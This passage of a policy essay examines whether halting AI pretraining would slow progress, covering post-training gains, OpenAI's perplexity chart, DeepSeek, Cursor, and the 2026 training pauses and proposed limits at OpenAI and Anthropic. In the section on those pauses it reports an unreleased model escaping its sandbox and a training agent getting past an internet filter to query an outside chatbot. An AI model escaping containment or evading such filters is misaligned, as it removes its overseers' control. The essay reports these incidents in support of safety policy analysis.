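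In a long halt, the most important question is whether developers can repeat these gains. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model as it improves and choosing new tasks that it can only just solve. If each round brings harder tasks within reach, the ceiling rises with the model. Their experiments cover only one round, however, and gains may not continue with further training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the model had failed in 256 attempts, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, which offset those gains. When the updates came only from problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, whereas updates from easier problems could lower it. These results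 favour the approach Zhang and colleagues recommend.

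## How far models advanced while pretraining stood almost still

The experiments so far cover weeks or months of training, mostly on small models, so they can't show how much a large company could gain from post-training over several years if its base models hardly improved. OpenAI's releases from 2023 to 2025 come close to testing this. Its base models apparently became only a little better at predicting the next token, yet its finished models improved enormously.

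### A flat line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The evidence is a chart of the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which the company published with Pachocki's post on 22 November 2026. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did better and scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Log-perplexity started to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

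Other reports give figures for two points late in the series. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The Free Press Journal reports a score of about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematics problems for OpenAI.

| Base model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
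| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to 0.82 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5.

Models improved a great deal between GPT-4, which scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, which scores 150. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 61 in 29 months, or one doubling about every five months. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off GPT-5's figure would still leave a factor of 49.

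The gains continued within the GPT-5 series. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives these scores, most of them from OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 17.6% (GPT-5.1) | 52.9% |
| GDPval (work tasks from 44 professional fields) | 38.8% (GPT-5) | 70.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in real software) | 50.8% (GPT-5.1) | 55.6% |
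| Answers to ChatGPT users with at least one error | 8.8% (GPT-5.1) | 6.2% |

GPT-5.2 came out only four weeks after GPT-5.1. The largest gains were in puzzles and professional work, while software engineering improved by about five points. OpenAI also reported better results in reading scientific diagrams, finding items on a computer screen and handling very long documents. If the loss stayed flat, it reflected none of this broad improvement.

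### Whether the loss really stayed flat

The chart may hide improvements that OpenAI made to its base models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. One possible reason is that the company changed how it splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 with GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary contains more long fragments, so the same program usually takes fewer tokens.

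This matters because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a file of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. The new vocabulary cuts the same file into 950 tokens. A model that predicted the file equally well would still have a total loss of 910, but its average would be 910 / 950, or 0.96, so it would look worse. To get back to 0.91, it would have to reduce its total loss by 5%. The chart would then show no change, although that improvement is more than half the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

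The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the effect can be larger. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on a standard collection of English text and found that differences in tokens can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. That is about 0.2 in log-perplexity, as much as the fall from GPT-3.5 to the models just below 0.8. Two vocabularies from the same company probably differ less than that, especially on code. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

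But if OpenAI kept the same vocabulary after GPT-4o, new vocabularies can't explain a flat line from then on. All of OpenAI's reasoning models came after GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o also scored close to 0.91, most of the progress Mowshowitz credits to post-training happened while both the vocabulary and the loss stayed the same.

Another weakness is the test text, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Code is easier to predict than ordinary writing. If the losses are calculated with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 is about 1.3 bits per token, less than half of the 3 bits that Ord gives for text late in pretraining. A base model could learn a lot about medicine or history without getting better at predicting OpenAI's software. Pachocki concedes that results on code are a weak guide to the overall ability of early models like GPT-2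 and GPT-3.

A fixed snapshot can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating newer models' advantage. Programmers keep adopting new tools and libraries, and a model that finished pretraining before those appeared will be worse at predicting code that uses them. Newer models would then score better just because their training text is more recent. In that case, the true difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be even smaller than it looks on the chart.

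OpenAI admits that the set of held-out code is small. Random error is probably small too, because even 100,000 tokens would give an average accurate to within about 0.01, and every model is tested on the same text. The greater risk is that a small sample overrepresents a few projects or programming habits. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

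Even an accurate loss figure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Programmers make some arbitrary choices, such as names, that no model could predict with certainty. According to Mint, Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor were 0.6, GPT-4 would be 0.31 above it, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.88, though barely visible on the chart, would remove about a tenth of the error that better prediction could remove.

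PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who point out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can be good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

Given these problems, the line may not be exactly flat. The base models probably improved in ways the measure doesn't show, because OpenAI had nearly three years to work on them. But these problems don't easily explain the contrast with 2026. The measure barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but it fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4's level and the model at 0.76, almost twice the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

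### What else changed between the models

OpenAI kept training new base models in these years even though the loss stayed flat. A pretraining halt would have prevented that training. The new models may have been valuable because they were cheaper rather than because they predicted better.

Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Developers could therefore have trained much bigger models but often chose not to, because the new reasoning methods were easier to scale on smaller ones, which take less time and compute to run in training environments. OpenAI made GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 for the same reason.

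Better methods let developers match an older base model with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could have matched GPT-4's base model by December 2025 with about a twentieth of the compute. Some of that saving would come from using fewer parameters. With a base model a fifth the size, the same reinforcement learning budget produces five times as many rollouts. OpenAI could then spend its compute on post-training instead of on running an oversized model.

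If pretraining had halted in 2023, OpenAI would have had to do its reinforcement learning on GPT-4. It could still have built reasoning models, but each experiment would have cost more and results would have come more slowly. A halt today would hinder this work less, because developers already have small, efficient base models.

OpenAI also trained its models on newer text. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, so OpenAI must have either pretrained a new base model or continued training an old one on recent material. Some of the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may come from this training, even if it left the average loss on company code unchanged. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether the two models share a base, so the jump on ARC-AGI-2 can't be attributed to post-training alone.

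The newer models also use much more compute to answer a question. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* shows how much this can affect benchmark scores. On the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3-preview, a version of o3 that OpenAI had shown in December 2024, still had the highest score in August 2025. It had solved nearly 80%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5, but at a much higher cost. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 solved 9.9% at $0.73 a task, while xAI's Grok 4 solved about 16% at $2 to $4. Comparing only the scores would credit training with gains that partly came from spending more on each puzzle.

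Using more tokens per answer explains only part of the progress, because models also became more efficient at reasoning. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's result on FrontierMath with about a ninth of the tokens.

### Sharing out the credit

How much of the gain to credit to post-training depends on how one counts longer reasoning. Ord (2025) divided the gains of reasoning models over their base models into two parts. Scores plotted against the amount of reasoning form a rising trend line. Reinforcement learning raises the base model's score to the start of this line, and longer reasoning then raises it along the line to the top score. On the benchmarks he examined, longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total gain, and reinforcement learning alone accounted for the remaining 18%, 37% and 8%.

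For the purposes of a halt, both parts count as post-training because, as Ord says, reinforcement learning enabled the models to benefit from longer reasoning. A rule that stopped new pretraining but allowed reinforcement learning would have allowed the whole gain, if companies could also pay for the longer answers. If regulators had also limited inference compute, most of the gain would have disappeared.

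Ord's division says nothing about improvements in the base models, so it can't settle how much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from post-training. A rough calculation can at least set a lower figure. OpenAI's GPT generations have historically been about 100 times apart in training compute, so on a logarithmic scale, the tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques is worth half a generation. The other contributions can go on the same scale:

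| Source of improvement, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute | GPT generations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning techniques | 10× | 0.50 |
| More training compute | at most about 3× | 0.24 |
| Better training methods, at 3× a year for 29 months | 14× | 0.57 |

On these numbers, post-training accounts for 0.50 of 1.31 generations, or just under two fifths. That share is probably too low. Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate is based on limited data, varies by benchmark, and covers only reasoning techniques, not other post-training improvements. The changes in the last two rows would also normally have lowered the loss, but OpenAI's chart shows hardly any fall. Companies seem to have used much of the efficiency to make base models cheaper.

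Mowshowitz's reading gives the upper figure for post-training's share of the gain, close to 100%. It assumes that a base model's loss on OpenAI's code captures everything pretraining contributes, which is too strong an assumption. A fair estimate is that post-training, together with the longer reasoning it made possible, produced more than half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Its share of the gain in factual knowledge was probably much smaller, because longer reasoning doesn't give a model information about events after its training ended.

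Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 supports this estimate. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but wasn't a reasoning model, and GPT-5 beat it at coding and search. On those tasks, post-training more than made up for GPT-5's weaker base model.

### New abilities at lower loss

Pachocki draws a different lesson from the same chart. In OpenAI's post, he describes pretraining as the step that creates an AI with capabilities nobody can easily predict, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit what is already there. He admits that progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between the phases, but he thinks it still holds.

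On this account, even the reasoning models succeeded because of GPT-4's pretraining. GPT-4 could already benefit from written reasoning when it came out in March 2023. This prompted OpenAI to train models specifically to reason in writing, and o1-mini followed in September 2024. In the years when pretraining barely advanced, OpenAI would then have been using up gains that GPT-4's pretraining had already made possible.

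His best example is mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it upgraded to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. A year of better post-training on weaker base models had apparently not been enough to produce such answers.

The timing fits his view, but the upgrade wasn't a controlled experiment. A new flagship model normally comes with new post-training as well as a new base, and OpenAI may also have let this one work longer on each problem. OpenAI could separate these causes by giving GPT-4's base model the best post-training of 2026 and testing it on the same problems. If it failed at all of them, however long it worked, Pachocki's case would be much stronger. If it solved a good number, the limit would have been post-training.

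Microsoft's MAI-2 Base offers another test, because it has about the same loss as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol but Microsoft does its own post-training. If the finished models were equally capable, that would suggest that loss largely determines ability, while a wide gap would suggest that post-training matters more. The comparison would be rough, since scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, PYMNTS reports.

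Pachocki and Mowshowitz can both accept that GPT-4's base model had a lot of unused ability and that post-training drew on it for years. They differ in emphasis. For a halt, the important question is how much unused ability remains. Pachocki expects further capabilities to emerge when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A halt would keep base models from reaching that level. But existing models already have a loss well below GPT-4's 0.91, and developers had only months to work with them, compared with nearly three years at GPT-4's level. These models may have abilities that nobody has yet learned to elicit.

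The gains of 2023 to 2025 are a poor guide to how fast models would improve during a halt on pretraining. Teaching models to reason at length was a one-time gain, and developers began when reinforcement learning took up a tiny part of their budgets. Another large gain from the same base model would need either another idea as important or the much greater spending that Ord describes.

### DeepSeek and Cursor

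DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company published the weights of V3's base model and built later models on it. The first step, R1's initial reinforcement learning run, is the easiest to interpret because it added no pretraining text and left the model's size unchanged. The whole 62-point gain on the AIME therefore came from post-training and the longer answers that the model learned to write. The AIME problems were also of the kind the model had practised.

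DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May using the same base model. Its later releases are harder to compare because they also involved more next-token training. For V3.1, released in August, DeepSeek put the V3 base through a much longer phase of next-token training on long documents before the usual post-training. V3.2 later changed how the model attends to earlier tokens, which required more next-token training to adjust the weights.

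A rule against all further next-token training would have ended this line of models with the R1 update of May 2025, while a rule against starting from random weights would have allowed every one of them. DeepSeek returned to next-token training within a year, which suggests that post-training alone could not easily deliver everything the company wanted, such as cheaper handling of long documents.

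Cursor has added much more training to an existing model. It reportedly built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and supplied most of the total compute itself, which would make the later training larger than the original pretraining. Even if Kimi K2.5 took no more compute than DeepSeek-V3, Cursor would have added over 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is 33 times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty and above the European Union's threshold for modified models.

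Cursor also reportedly used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model. A company would be unlikely to do this twice if the returns had vanished after a small fraction of the compute, as the flattening curves for a fixed set of problems might suggest. Cursor can keep finding new tasks because programmers bring it more every day and a program can often check the results.

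Cursor's customers want better code, however, so the company has no particular reason to preserve or improve the model's other skills. A high score for Composer 2 on programming tests would therefore be weak evidence of general capability. Comparing it with Kimi K2.5 on mathematics, law and medicine would be a better test. The experiments on smaller models suggest it would probably have gained in mathematics but not in law or medicine.

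## The pauses and limits of 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training for safety reasons. OpenAI's pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's longest pause delayed a pretraining run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training". Both companies have since proposed industry-wide limits, which differ in how they treat further training of existing models.

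### What each company stopped

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describes a pause in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, which presumably means the training that gets a model ready for release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* says the pause lasted a little more than two weeks. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, but in mid-September The Indian Express still described the company's largest run as reportedly on hold.

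| Company and time | What stopped | What the wording left out | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Pretraining | After just over two weeks; the largest run on 28 August, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, late September | Tool-using work on its most capable models | Weaker models, and possibly training without tools | OpenAI set a condition, not a date |
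| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other environments, and pretraining | After several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, all training of those models stopped. If it also describes training, OpenAI could have continued pretraining them or training them to solve mathematics problems in writing. Either way, the pause severely limited training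 for programming and office work, because a model has to run code or open files to do those tasks.

OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By 22 November, according to Mowshowitz, the company's loss chart covered GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. The chart shows measurements of base models, so we can't infer from it when OpenAI restarted tool-using training.

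Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It later delayed pretraining for a different reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the next model. He says that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

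Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that comparison measures the commercial cost of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities, using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The median estimate was two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because research continues while the run is delayed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei concedes in a note in his essay that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it.

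### Whether Anthropic moved its compute to post-training

A company that postpones a pretraining run can use the chips for something else. The LessWrong commenter Archimedes suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training them, as it would have done anyway.

Others in the discussion trusted Anthropic more. One expected an employee to blow the whistle if the company used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. Another thought that Amodei wouldn't sacrifice the company's reputation for a minor gain. But Anthropic had promised only to delay pretraining, so it could move every chip to reinforcement learning and still keep its word. The replies would be convincing against an accusation that Anthropic was lying about pretraining, which Archimedes hadn't made.

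Post-training very probably continued. Mathur reports that Anthropic was strengthening its reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, which would make little sense if it had stopped using them. The company also began requiring restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it would have finished post-training them by then.

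Whether post-training grew is much less certain. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. That should slow the development of new training tasks and methods. But the moves don't show whether Anthropic changed how much compute it used for post-training, and a smaller team can still run existing environments for longer. Even if Anthropic doubled its reinforcement learning compute, Ord's slope would suggest only a small, one-time gain.

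The blog Tech Trenches raises the broader problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. To answer Archimedes, though, Anthropic would have to publish how it divided its compute before and during the delay.

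### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and describes what developers must achieve before they go past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as log-perplexity falls, and models to detect more often that someone is testing or training them. PYMNTS points out that he hasn't named a first limit or a date.

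A limit on log-perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on FLOP. Under a FLOP limit, a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a better base model with the same compute. A log-perplexity limit prevents this, whether a person or an AI system found the method. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason and thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

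Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). If an OpenAI model had a loss of 0.80 per token, an equally good predictor that used 20% more tokens would have a loss of 0.67, below the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy and that the company hadn't yet made a specific proposal.

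Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its log-perplexity becomes infinite the first time such a token appears in the test text, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once. However, a company might have ordinary reasons to train on unusual data or predict several tokens at a time, and either could change the score. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden.

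Even when measured honestly, the metric leaves out post-training. Pachocki lists this as one of its weaknesses, and his "other measurements" might make up for it, but he doesn't specify them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that developers could do unlimited post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting only pretraining would not be enough. He would start by halting all training until developers had agreed on rules.

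Larsen and colleagues think this gap could make the limit ineffective. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as a system that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. Such a system could most likely build still smarter AI without breaking the perplexity limit.

This is a forecast, and it leaves open to what extent further post-training depends on better base models. Pachocki's account counts against the forecast, because he thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through better prediction. If he is right, post-training might stop yielding gains before it produced a complete researcher. The experiments on smaller models partly support both sides. Programming is among the easiest skills to improve with reinforcement learning, but choosing a good research question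 is much harder for a program to grade.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway. They argue that a partial rule still slows what it covers, and that once companies accept one real limit, they can add others for post-training. The rule would do harm if governments and companies adopted it instead of something stronger, but Larsen and colleagues think the benefit probably outweighs this risk.

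### Overhang

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit kept companies from using them. This stock of unused methods is called an overhang. A company that left the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could apply them all at once.

Suppose a limit holds for twelve months while research continues at its usual pace, and a company then needs three months to put what it has learned into a new base model. By month 15, the company is back where it would have been without the limit. Because fifteen months of progress arrive in three, the people who test the model or prepare for its effects have to cope with a much larger jump.

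An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. In the example, safety researchers get a year in which base models don't improve. Amodei argues that such time is far more useful now than in 2023, because today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can study how such behavior goes wrong. Larsen and colleagues add that the later jump in progress may never come, since governments could keep the limit or relax it gradually.

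Larsen and colleagues point out that when companies can keep improving their finished models, a smaller overhang of unused progress builds up than under a limit on overall capability. The later jump is smaller because a halt on pretraining alone slows progress less. A strict limit on post-training would provide more time, but it would leave developers with a second stock of methods to apply when it ended.

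Their preferred remedy is to limit research on pretraining methods as well as pretraining itself. This resembles the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, and in both cases it is hard to decide which experiments count.

### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes five principles for legislation, two of which would directly slow development.

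Under one proposal, a government agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety and security standards. It could block the training or use of a model that reached a threshold without meeting the standards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises this as a preference for blocking over compute caps, and notes that the agency could act before a model presented an imminent risk.

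Anthropic had earlier circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have sought a court order against a model, and it would have had to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Decoder describes an Anthropic framework that applied to developers who trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that used 5×10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a published model would fall outside the framework unless the original pretraining also counted. Anthropic proposed moving to capability-based criteria later, since dangerous models will probably need less compute.

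Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects endless disputes about whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing risks is immature. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If they are right, an agency would have to either block nearly every model near the frontier or approve models on weak evidence.

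Amodei's second idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. During that time, a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones couldn't help improve future frontier models. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it influenced the next one.

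Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During this time, researchers can use the model for safety and security work if the company considers it safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and that nobody outside checks whether it follows the rule. A tool that finds faults in a training program can also make the program faster, so an inspector would need to see what each job was for.

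Lifland's projections suggest that even a short wait matters more than the delay to pretraining:

| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

He stresses that both sets of numbers are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay to the second milestone is longer, presumably because the rule holds up more generations of models. He would still prefer a longer period, and he thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and cooperation with China.

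### A model improved only by coding practice

Suppose a company starts no new pretraining and instead spends six months training its best existing model with reinforcement learning to write software and run machine-learning experiments. The finished model is a much better programmer and somewhat better at mathematics.

Pachocki's perplexity limit wouldn't apply, because the base model and its score are unchanged. It might apply if the company had continued pretraining on code. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, Hindustan Times reports, so more next-token training on similar text would probably lower the loss. A company close to the limit would have a good reason to choose reinforcement learning, which can improve the same skill without affecting the score.

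Capability thresholds suit this case better, since an agency can test the finished model however the company trained it. The tests would have to cover programming and AI research, as well as more obvious dangers such as biology and cyberattacks. The agency would also need to know when to test. Amodei wants risk assessments whenever a company begins training or internally using a "new frontier model", and a company might argue that a fine-tuned old model isn't new. Requiring tests after a set amount of further training, or after any large gain on standard benchmarks, would avoid that argument.

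But even if a model clearly crossed the threshold, the company could go ahead with it by meeting the safety standards. Thresholds of this kind slow a company whose safeguards lag behind its models, without limiting how much a model can improve through coding practice if its safeguards keep up.

The waiting period would apply if the coding model counted as significantly more capable. This is easy to judge after a single six-month run but harder if the company updates the model every two weeks. If each update lengthened the tasks the model could complete by 10%, thirteen updates would make them about 3.5 times as long, though no single update would look significant. The agency could compare each version with the last one that completed its wait, instead of with the previous update.

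*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more direct limit on the work behind such a model. Companies would record how many chip-hours each job used, which model and data it involved, and what it was for. They would then reduce the share of compute spent on making AI more capable, from 66% to 20% in one example, and use more for serving customers and other purposes. Reinforcement learning to improve programming would presumably count towards the 20%, as would the small experiments that a pretraining delay does not restrict.

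Their plan has weaknesses too. The company could still spend the whole 20% on coding practice, and more efficient methods would let it get more from that share. Once the restriction ended, it could quickly move the chips back to capability research, which is another form of overhang. The records are also hard to check. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but that simpler record-keeping would not be reliable enough.

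### How coding models could speed up the next pretraining run

Coding practice matters to a pretraining halt partly because AI research is largely programming. A better coding model can write the software for an experiment, run it on a small model, find the mistakes and try again. This lets researchers test more ideas about architecture, data and learning rates. They can do much of this testing in runs too small for a halt to cover, and save the successful methods for the next large run.

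There is some evidence that this has begun. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Tech Trenches, found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that contribution came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR considered most informative. Tech Trenches objects that some of the same models became worse at its author's everyday programming during that time. This is only one customer's experience, but gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messy ones.

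OpenAI is more cautious about crediting AI for its progress. The Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that AI's ability to build the next generation was the main cause of the faster progress since the summer. The two companies may have used AI differently, and a fall in pretraining loss isn't the same as progress on finished tasks.

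Pachocki expects the effect on pretraining to grow. He points out that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open mathematics problems. He doubts that AI will speed up alignment and monitoring enough to keep pace.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a run after a one-year halt would roughly match a run before it that used three times as many FLOP. If coding models doubled the speed of efficiency research, it would match one that used nine times as many. Over a six-week delay, efficiency would rise by about 14% at the normal rate and 29% at the doubled one.

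The doubled figures are probably too high. METR measured how fast finished models improved, not how fast training methods did, and faster programming doesn't provide more chips for experiments. Researchers also couldn't test their ideas at full scale during a halt. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a company might have to discard some of the methods it had saved, or spend its first months after the halt finding out which ones still worked.
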